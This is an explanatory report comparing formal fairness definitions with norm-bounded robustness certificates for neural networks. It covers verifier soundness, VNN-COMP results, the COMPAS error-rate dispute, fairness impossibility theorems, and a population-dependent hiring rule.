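# Formal Definitions of Fairness in Machine Learning and Why They Are Harder to Verify than Norm-Bounded Robustness

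## What a robustness certificate proves and how it is computed

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, depend on characteristics like sex, race or age in ways they should not. Researchers have proposed many formal definitions. Some compare how often different groups get the favourable decision, or how often the system makes mistakes about them. Others compare one person with another, or with a hypothetical version of the same person. Neural network verification is a separate field that developed around safety-critical software. Programs called verifiers take a trained network and a precise statement about its behaviour, and try either to prove the statement for every input it covers or to find an input that violates it.

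Most work in verification concerns robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's decision. Verifiers can also handle some fairness statements, but with more difficulty, for several unrelated reasons. Some fairness statements take more computation to check, some require information that nobody has, and for others people disagree about which statement is worth proving. This report uses robustness as the baseline for all of these comparisons.

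### Classifiers, specifications and verifiers

A classifier network takes a list of numbers x (the pixels of an image, or an applicant's age, income and debts), computes one score for each possible decision, and chooses the decision with the highest score. If the only decisions are yes and no, we need only the yes score minus the no score, s(x), which is positive for yes and negative for no. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

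When the input describes a person, one of its numbers may encode a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that the decision should not unfairly depend on. A robustness verifier handles that number the same way it handles the rest of the input.

A verifier tries to prove a specification, which usually has the form "for every input x in this region, some function g of the input and the network's output is at least zero". *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives the two standard requirements on a verifier. It is sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine. It is complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time for every network. Soundness alone is not enough, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that tests a million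 random inputs and reports a proof if it finds no violation always gives an answer, but it is unsound because it may have missed an input that violates the specification. A certificate is a statement that a sound method has proved, as opposed to a score on test data.

### Local robustness

Fix an input x₀, a norm (a way of measuring the size of a change) and a radius ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

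for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε, the network gives x the same label as x₀.

Three norms cover most uses. L∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. The set of allowed inputs is a ball around x₀, and for L∞ the ball is a box, since each coordinate can move by up to ε independently. For images, an L∞ radius of 8/255 lets every pixel value shift by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

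*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses this definition, which does not require the prediction to be correct, so a network can be robust at an input it misclassifies. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses a stricter version in which the network must give every point of the ball x₀'s label in the data.

The robustness radius at x₀ is the largest ε for which the claim holds. A complete verifier can in principle determine it. An incomplete verifier certifies a smaller radius, and *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) measures a method's tightness by the size of that radius.

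### Two certificates with a formula

For a linear classifier the radius has an exact formula. Let s(x) = w·x + b, and suppose s(x₀) is positive. A change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. Hölder's inequality bounds that change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm L_q is the dual of Lₚ: L1 is the dual of L∞, and L2 is its own dual. For every w there is a δ that turns the inequality into an equality, so the worst possible drop in the score within radius ε is exactly ε‖w‖_q. The decision holds as long as that drop is smaller than the score, which gives

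radius = |w·x₀ + b| / ‖w‖_q.

A linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and bias 0 gives the input (3, 2) a score of 2·3 − 2 = 4. The certified radius is this score divided by the dual norm of the weights. For L∞ the dual norm is 2 + 1 = 3, so the radius is 4/3. Lowering the first coordinate and raising the second by 4/3 gives (5/3, 10/3), where the score is zero. For L2 the dual norm is √5, so the radius is 4/√5, about 1.79, and the nearest boundary point is (1.4, 2.8). Computing the certificate requires no search, and the result is both sound and exact.

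Stacking linear layers without any ReLU changes little, because the whole network is still one linear map. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that the standard verification questions about such networks are linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time. The paper also reports that if the weights are uncertain, even within very narrow intervals, verifying these networks becomes complete for ∃ℝ, a class that contains all of NP.

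The other closed form, randomized smoothing, applies to a network of any size, at the price of changing the classifier. Choose a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the winning label A has probability at least p_A under the noise and every other label has probability at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier keeps the label A for every change of L2 size below

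R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two labels this simplifies to R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof rests on a worst case. Among all classifiers that choose A with probability p_A around x₀, the one that loses A fastest as the input moves is a linear one, and for a linear one the calculation is easy. The weights (2, −1) show the connection: under Gaussian noise the score at (3, 2) stays positive with probability Φ(4/(σ√5)), and putting that into the formula returns 4/√5 for any σ.

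Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so users estimate it by sampling and take a lower confidence bound. The number of samples limits the radius they can certify. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label A, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.993 and the radius is at most 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, all labeled A, the maximum is 3.81σ, so using a hundred times as many samples increases it by only about 55%. There is also a one in a thousand chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes the guarantees from smoothing as probabilistic. They apply to the smoothed classifier and give no assurance about a single run of the original network.

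### Why a ReLU network has no such formula

A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show the problem. It has one input x, hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), and score s = h₁ − h₂. At x₀ = 1 the score is 1. We want to know whether the decision is the same for every x within 0.6 of x₀.

Interval bound propagation answers by pushing a range through the network one operation at a time.

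1. The input lies in [0.4, 1.6].
2. The sums entering the neurons therefore lie in [0.4, 1.6] and [−0.6, 0.6].
3. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies in [0.4, 1.6] and h₂ in [0, 0.6].
4. The score is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and at most 1.6 − 0 = 1.6.

The lower bound is negative, so the method does not certify the decision, even though the decision is safe. The score equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, so its true minimum on this range is 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, at x = 0.4, with the largest h₂, at x = 1.6, and no single input produces both. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, and they certify this network only for radii below 0.5, although the true radius is 1.

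Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the region whenever the bounds are inconclusive. In this example, we can split the range at x = 1. On [0.4, 1], h₂ is zero, so the score is at least 0.4. On [1, 1.6], the first neuron is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.6, so the score is again at least 0.4. Both pieces pass, which completes the proof. In the general algorithm that Boetius and colleagues describe, the verifier picks a piece and computes its bounds. It discards the piece if the lower bound is high enough, reports a violation if the upper bound is below zero, and otherwise splits the piece again. With suitable rules for choosing and splitting pieces, the algorithm is complete.

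Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. The CROWN family of methods bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input instead of using plain ranges. On this range, h₂ lies below the line 0.5x − 0.2, so the score is at least x − (0.5x − 0.2) = 0.5x + 0.2. This is at least 0.4, so no split is needed.

Lipschitz constants offer another way to generalise the linear formula. If the score can change by at most L per unit of input, then s(x₀)/L is a valid radius. In the two-neuron network, the smallest such L is 1, which gives the exact radius. Computing the smallest L is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Multiplying a constant for each layer is easier, but it gives 2 in this network, which halves the radius. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) describes such bounds as often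 very loose.

A verifier can also split on neurons instead of inputs. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its positive input through) or inactive (it returns zero), and once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presented one of the first dedicated verifiers, pointed out that n neurons can give up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. A neuron that stays in the same state over the whole region needs no split, so the number of combinations to check depends on how many neurons can be in either state, which are called unstable.

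Probably no method avoids the blow-up in general, because any instance of 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of logic, can be written as a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring that at least one of three literals (variables or negated variables) be true, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies them all. The corresponding network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, and 1 − x represents "not x". A clause with literals a, b and c becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. For inputs of 0 or 1, the sum of these terms equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true. Requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) to equal ½ for each variable excludes fractional inputs, because between 0 and 1 the expression reaches ½ only at the two ends. A verifier that could quickly decide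 whether any input meets all these conditions could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Katz and colleagues announced that the problem is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. One gap was in the step that forces inputs to behave like true and false. The proof also assumed that one can guess a violating input and check it, without showing that such an input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and solve the remaining linear program. They also show that the problem is still hard with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding a violation, and proving that none exists is its complement. Either way, a formula for the exact radius computable in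 polynomial time would imply P = NP.

This result still holds even though in October 2026 two papers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. NP-completeness does not depend on that conjecture, though many finer lower bounds do. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker but still plausible hypothesis can support similar arguments. The new algorithms should not speed up verification in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that methods of the type it studies gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

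### How far verifiers reach

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives a better idea of ordinary cases. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. All tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. They earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen tools and 3,373 instances in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Vibecheck came second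 in 2026, solving 56 fewer instances. A team at Stony Brook University produced this verifier in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The overall figure hides a wide spread. These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters) | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 |
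| Random 3-SAT formulas encoded as ReLU networks | 50 | 50 | 100 of 100 |
| VGG-16 (image classifier, 138 million parameters) | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet residual network (3.6 million parameters) | 139 | 38 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks (2.5 to 3.8 million parameters) | 127 | 33 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be certifiable | 27 | 11 | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers (about 70,000 parameters) | 123 | 0 | 123 of 200 |

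Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks. Some of the original queries took days or never finished, and the time limit is now 116 seconds. The second row uses essentially the same construction as the hardness proof, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every instance. Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the tools had no trouble with the largest network in the table but did with the smallest transformers. However, the input regions also differ, and some of the VGG-16 specifications let only one pixel vary.

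The sixth row comes from networks trained to be easy to certify, with instances chosen to include hard ones. The organisers drew these instances from a set of 60,000 queries. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of the full set, and on 14% for the worst of the six models. Robustness at these radii also reduces accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but was both correct and provably robust at radius 2/255 on only 66.0%. At 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

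A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers because of bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, a respected tool that came fourth, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, on a benchmark whose proposers deliberately hide counterexamples from standard attacks. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for the winner. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every instance with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers as a result. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks compute with rounding, and the two can disagree close to a decision boundary. The organisers list machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

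None of the thirty benchmarks in the two tracks was about fairness. Until 2026, the competition's specification language could not express a property that involves running the same network twice, which is necessary to compare its outputs for two people.

### What the robustness query gets for free

A robustness specification is defined relative to a given reference input x₀. It uses a distance metric that the field accepts, which is easy to defend for images because all pixels share the same unit. The claim covers only a small neighbourhood of x₀, which reduces the computation needed because most ReLUs keep the same state there. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that Reluplex could check local robustness for networks of several hundred neurons, but could handle only a few dozen neurons when the same kind of claim had to hold across a whole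 input domain.

The query also needs no data about a population. A certificate for one loan applicant is true or false however many similar applicants exist, whereas a group-fairness claim has no truth value until someone specifies a distribution of people. A single robustness figure for a whole model does depend on a population. The 66.0% above, for example, is a share of test images and would be different for another test set.

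Requiring robustness at every input does not solve this problem. Any classifier that uses both labels has a decision boundary, and points on it have radius zero, as on the line x₂ = 2x₁ in the linear example. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) considers a more lenient global definition, which allows either label within a strip of width ε, and finds that only very artificial functions satisfy it.

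The norm ball is a narrow convention. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) uses "robustness" for acceptable behaviour under noise, shifts in the data, corrupted labels and deliberate attacks, and a small ball around one input captures only part of this. The team behind the verifier Marabou observes that most work deals with handcrafted perturbations and neglects the shifts that occur in the real world. Its benchmark runs a digit classifier on images from a generative model that shears handwritten digits, and places the ball around the generator's settings instead of the pixels. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 instances, but each proof covers only the distortions that this generator can produce. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) considers malware detection, where an attacker appends harmless bytes to a file and the size of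 the change in any norm is irrelevant.

Robustness is even harder to specify for text. One benchmark in the 2026 competition converts sentences to lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around all the paraphrases of a given sentence. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 such boxes. But a box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may not be anything a person could type.

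The ball itself poses a similar problem for records about people, because an L∞ ball of radius 1 treats one year of age and one dollar of income as changes of equal size. Rescaling the features fixes this, but whoever chooses the scale also decides which people count as neighbours.

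## COMPAS: group definitions of fairness that cannot all hold

Definitions that compare whole groups use rates rather than distances between people, so they don't need such a scale. But there are several rates to compare, and when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, making one rate equal usually makes others unequal. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants in the United States.

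### The 2016 dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 carry the label "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". In 2016 a team of journalists checked these scores against the later records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and explained their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations, and they grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk". These are their counts for Black and white defendants:

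| Defendants | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

ProPublica compared Black and white defendants with the same outcome. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a higher-risk label. Among those with a new arrest, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk label. The journalists concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

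Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It compared defendants who had the same label. In the table above, 63.0% of the Black defendants labeled higher-risk were arrested again (1,369 of 2,174), compared with 59.1% of the white defendants with that label (505 of 854). The label therefore indicated roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

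Both findings use the same 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly labelled higher risk. Those 805 are 44.8% of the Black defendants with no new arrest and 37.0% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk. For white defendants, the corresponding figures are 23.5% and 40.9%. So among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were much more likely to have been labelled higher risk, but a higher-risk label was slightly more likely to be wrong if the defendant was white. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also covers a dispute about samples and statistical models, but the disagreement over denominators doesn't depend on it.

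### Five definitions

Let A be a person's group, and let Y = 1 if the target outcome (here, a new arrest) occurs. Let D = 1 if the system predicts that outcome (here, by assigning the higher-risk label), and let S be the underlying score. Each definition requires certain conditional probabilities to be the same for every group a.

| Definition | Must be equal across groups | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
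| Demographic parity | P(D=1 ∣ A=a) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Equal opportunity | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, A=a), the true positive rate (TPR) | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Equalized odds | the TPR, and also P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, A=a), the false positive rate (FPR) | 72.0% and 44.8% | 52.3% and 23.5% |
| Predictive parity | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, A=a), the positive predictive value (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Calibration | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=a), for every score s | low 35.0%, higher 63.0% | low 28.8%, higher 59.1% |

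Equal opportunity requires only one half of equalized odds, usually equal true positive rates, because people want the positive decision in hiring or lending. Defendants scored by COMPAS want the negative decision, so the closest equivalent is equal false positive rates. COMPAS fails both versions because both rates differ between groups.

The calibration row is a coarse check because the published table groups the ten scores into two labels. Chouldechova (2017) plotted all ten scores in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found COMPAS approximately calibrated. Many authors use a stricter definition of calibration, in which the score must also equal the probability, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity at a given cutoff, because scores above the cutoff can be distributed differently in each group. With a cutoff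 of 4, for example, most people above it might score 5 in one group and 9 in the other.

Moving the cutoff doesn't remove the disparity. Chouldechova found approximate predictive parity at every cutoff of 4 or higher, but unequal error rates at all cutoffs. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high risk.

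### Why equal predictive values forced unequal error rates

Take a group of n people with base rate p. The outcome occurs for np of them, and the system misses a share FNR (the false negative rate, 1 − TPR), so there are np(1−FNR) true positives. The other n(1−p) people don't have the outcome, and the system wrongly flags a share FPR of them, which makes n(1−p)·FPR false positives. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is (1−PPV)/PPV. Therefore

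n(1−p)·FPR = (1−PPV)/PPV · np(1−FNR),

and dividing by n(1−p) gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR).

It holds for any classifier that has at least one true positive, however good or bad. The Broward County figures satisfy it:

Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first factor is the odds of a new arrest, which the system cannot change. The base rate is 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants, so the odds are 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal across the groups, the false positive rate would also have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants.

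Equalizing the false positive rates would require a large change in another statistic. If Black defendants had the same PPV (59.1%) and false positive rate (23.5%) as white defendants, their false negative rate would have to be 68%, compared with 28% in the data. If both groups instead had the white group's false positive and false negative rates, the PPV would be 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same label differently depending on race.

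The one exception is when PPV is 1 in both groups. The middle factor is then zero, and so is the false positive rate, whatever the base rates are. A system that never flags anyone wrongly but misses half of the reoffenders in each group satisfies all three equalities, so the usual description of this exception as perfect prediction is slightly too strong for these three rates. Such a system fails only if we also require the share of reoffenders among people labeled low-risk to be the same in both groups. That share is p·FNR / (p·FNR + 1 − p), which increases with p unless FNR is zero.

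*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the general pattern with simulated data. The score is calibrated by construction, the groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and their error rates differ at every threshold.

### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They consider three conditions:

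- Calibration within groups: among the people in a group with score v, a share v have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction. The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so

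(1−p)x + py = p.

The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, x and y must therefore satisfy this equation for two different values of p, and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and giving everyone the score p satisfies all three conditions. That score is useless for telling people apart, although more informative scores may exist.

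The result holds for any method of computing the scores, including risk estimates by human judges. Access to the protected attribute doesn't remove the conflict between the definitions.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. A group with base rate p receives positive decisions at a rate of p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR. If two groups have equal TPR and equal FPR, their positive rates differ by the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR). Demographic parity then requires TPR = FPR, so the decision carries no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this pair, which most earlier work had left aside. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that when base rates differ, no useful and imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity at every threshold, equalized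 odds at every threshold, and calibration. Demographic parity and predictive parity can still both hold at a single cutoff, because predictive parity places no condition on people with the negative label.

### How severe the conflict is in practice

These theorems concern exact equality, which few people require. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. In this version, if the conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. But when the tolerance is a few percentage points, base rates can still differ substantially and predictions can be far from perfect.

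Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculated what share of all combinations of FPR and FNR is possible if FPR, FNR and accuracy may each differ by up to γ between groups whose base rates differ by d. The share is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d², which is 97% for the Broward County gap of 12 points and a tolerance of 5 points. This overstates how easy the problem is, because the possible combinations include the error rates of a coin flip.

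They then replaced accuracy with PPV and looked for solutions in five real datasets with 16 prediction tasks. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the rates for rural and urban pupils differed by 12 points, they found acceptable selections of anywhere from 5% to 90% of pupils. For the German exam, where the gap was 18 points, they found none. They also found none for the Ukrainian-language exam, where boys and girls differed by only 6 points but the outcome was rare in both groups. The search picked people using their recorded outcomes, so it shows that a suitable set of people exists, but a model that sees only their features might not be able to find it.

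Their datasets did not include COMPAS, but the Broward County table allows a rough check. Suppose someone randomly relabels 45% of the higher-risk Black defendants and 15% of the higher-risk white defendants as low risk. On average, the PPVs stay at 63% and 59%, the false positive rates become 24.7% and 19.9%, and the false negative rates become 60.4% and 55.6%. All three gaps are now under 5 points. However, the procedure treats people differently by race, and the share of reoffenders with a higher-risk label falls from 65% to 41%. A cleverer method would reduce that share less, but this one shows that the approximate definitions are compatible here and that satisfying them together can have serious drawbacks.

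Matsui Smola and Smola give a way to separate the unavoidable part of a disparity from the rest. For a yes-or-no decision, their bound is

|TPR − FPR| × (base-rate gap) ≤ (gap in positive rates) + (larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR).

In Broward County, TPR exceeds FPR by 27 points for Black defendants and 29 for white defendants. For a classifier this informative, the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds must add up to at least 3.5 points, but the actual gaps add up to 45. The conflict between these two definitions therefore explains very little of the disparity ProPublica found. Most of it accompanies predictive parity, and a tool without predictive parity could come close to satisfying the other two definitions.

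They also trained new models on COMPAS data and two income datasets and computed the best achievable trade-offs. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, exact equalized odds did not worsen predictions for the group whose outcomes were harder to predict. Predictions for the other group were less informative than they could have been. However, an earlier analysis of Broward County, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), found that fairness constraints on pretrial release can have large drawbacks in practice.

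Enforcing even one definition can increase disparity. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a standard fix, setting a separate cutoff for each group, in eight evaluations including COMPAS. The fix reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the initial gap in positive rates was above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points. The five failures in the large-gap cases all reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cutoffs on held-out data, so they seem to come more from sampling error than from a conflict between definitions.

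Given this evidence, I think the theorems are true but a poor guide to the size of the problem, which depends on the base rates, the tolerance and the pair of definitions. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) goes further and defends keeping several inconsistent metrics in use.

### Whether the base rates are right

All these results take the base rates as given, but the Broward County base rates are doubtful. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in their dataset. Correcting the error lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the PPVs, but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates. The journalists' main finding therefore still holds, but the base rates and PPVs in the calculations above are probably too high.

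The records show arrests, but the score is supposed to predict crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people without a new arrest may have reoffended. If police catch one group more often than another, the measured base rates will differ even if behaviour doesn't. The Broward County gap in base rates would disappear if Black reoffenders were 31% more likely than white reoffenders to be arrested, but we can't tell from the table whether they were. Better data could shrink the conflict, but the theorem would still apply because the identity holds for whichever outcome we choose.

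Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question a different assumption, that base rates stay fixed whatever the system does. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule partly because of how the system will classify them. An institution can first equalize the error rates and then adjust the rewards or penalties until both groups comply equally often. Equalized odds and predictive parity then both hold. But people with the same classification may face different penalties depending on their group, which many would consider worse than the original problem.

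### Which definition suits which decision

The choice between definitions depends partly on what happens to the people the system flags. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives the maximum penalty to high-risk defendants and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If that difference is 12 months, the Broward County rates imply that Black defendants who don't reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who don't. This is a strong argument for equal false positive rates when a label leads to punishment.

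But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. A reoffender wrongly labeled low risk then misses out on that support, so the false negative rate matters more. If agencies used the COMPAS labels this way, white defendants would be at a disadvantage.

Predictive parity and calibration matter most when a person reads the score and makes the final decision. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score means different things in different groups, the reader has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending and better suited to hiring or admissions. These arguments narrow the choice, but they support two incompatible definitions in a case like COMPAS, where the label affects people's liberty and a judge must interpret it.

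### What this means for a verifier

Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier has a PPV of exactly 60% in both groups, and the base rates are those of Broward County. The identity then gives FPR = 0.706(1−FNR) for Black defendants and FPR = 0.433(1−FNR) for white defendants. A PPV of 60% requires some true positives, so 1−FNR is above zero in both groups, and the groups cannot have both equal FPRs and equal FNRs. Proving predictive parity therefore also proves that equalized odds fails. Someone has to choose the specification before running the verifier, and that choice can determine whether the classifier passes.

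Robustness has no comparable conflict. A network can be robust at an input under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms at once, though the choice of norm affects how much a certificate guarantees. For example, a proof for the L∞ ball of radius ε also covers the L2 ball of the same radius, which lies inside it.

Matsui Smola and Smola show that if the groups' features have different distributions, satisfying any finite set of criteria leaves some other criterion violated, even when base rates are equal. However, their very broad notion of a criterion includes any difference between the groups in the average of some function of the features, whether or not that function affects a decision. On COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the two best criteria were satisfied was too small to measure.

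A verifier also needs information that the network doesn't contain. Equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all refer to Y, the true outcome, so a proof needs a joint distribution of features and outcomes. If outcomes are recorded incorrectly, as in the Broward County data, the specification will be wrong too, and a valid proof will establish the wrong statement. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem because it requires only a distribution of people's features.

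## A short hiring rule: why demographic parity depends on the population

The same hiring rule, with only two conditions, can satisfy demographic parity for one pool of applicants and violate it for another, depending only on the distribution of applicants. We can check both results with a table of the normal distribution.

### The rule and its applicants

An employer offers a job to anyone whose college ranks 5th or better, or who has more than 5 years of experience. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) uses this rule to introduce a verifier called VeriFair. Bastani and colleagues adapted it from a similar rule that Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues used in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) to introduce an earlier verifier, FairSquare.

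How often men and women get offers depends on both the hiring rule and the population model, which is a probability distribution over people's features. In the VeriFair example, half of the applicants are men. College rank follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10 for everyone. Years of experience have a standard deviation of 5 in both groups, but the mean is 15 for men and 10 for women. The model is crude (it gives about 2% of the women negative experience), but it keeps the arithmetic short.

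The specification requires women's offer rate to be at least 0.8 times men's. This follows the "80% rule", an American guideline for detecting discrimination in hiring.

An applicant gets no offer only if both conditions fail. Rank and experience are independent within each group, so we can multiply the two probabilities:

1. The cutoff for rank is two standard deviations below the mean, so 97.7% of applicants in both groups fail the first condition.
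2. Five years of experience is two standard deviations below the mean for men and one below it for women. The second condition therefore fails for 2.3% of men and 15.9% of women.
3. Men's offer rate is 1 − 0.977 × 0.023 = 0.978, and women's is 1 − 0.977 × 0.159 = 0.845.

The ratio is 0.86, so the rule passes. Now suppose women have 8 years of experience on average. Five years is then 0.6 standard deviations below their mean, 27.4% of women fail the second condition, and their offer rate falls to 0.732. The ratio is 0.75, so the rule fails. The result changes from pass to fail when women's mean experience drops below about 8.8 years.

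| Applicants | Mean experience, men and women | Offer rates, men and women | Ratio | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 15 and 10 | 97.8% and 84.5% | 0.86 | passes |
| Women less experienced | 15 and 8 | 97.8% and 73.2% | 0.75 | fails |
| Everyone 5 years less | 10 and 5 | 84.5% and 51.1% | 0.61 | fails |
| Everyone 5 years more | 20 and 15 | 99.9% and 97.8% | 0.98 | passes |

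Men have five more years of experience than women in three of these rows, but the rule violates the specification in one of the three. An employer who used this rule for both senior and junior posts could satisfy the specification for the senior posts but violate it for the junior ones.

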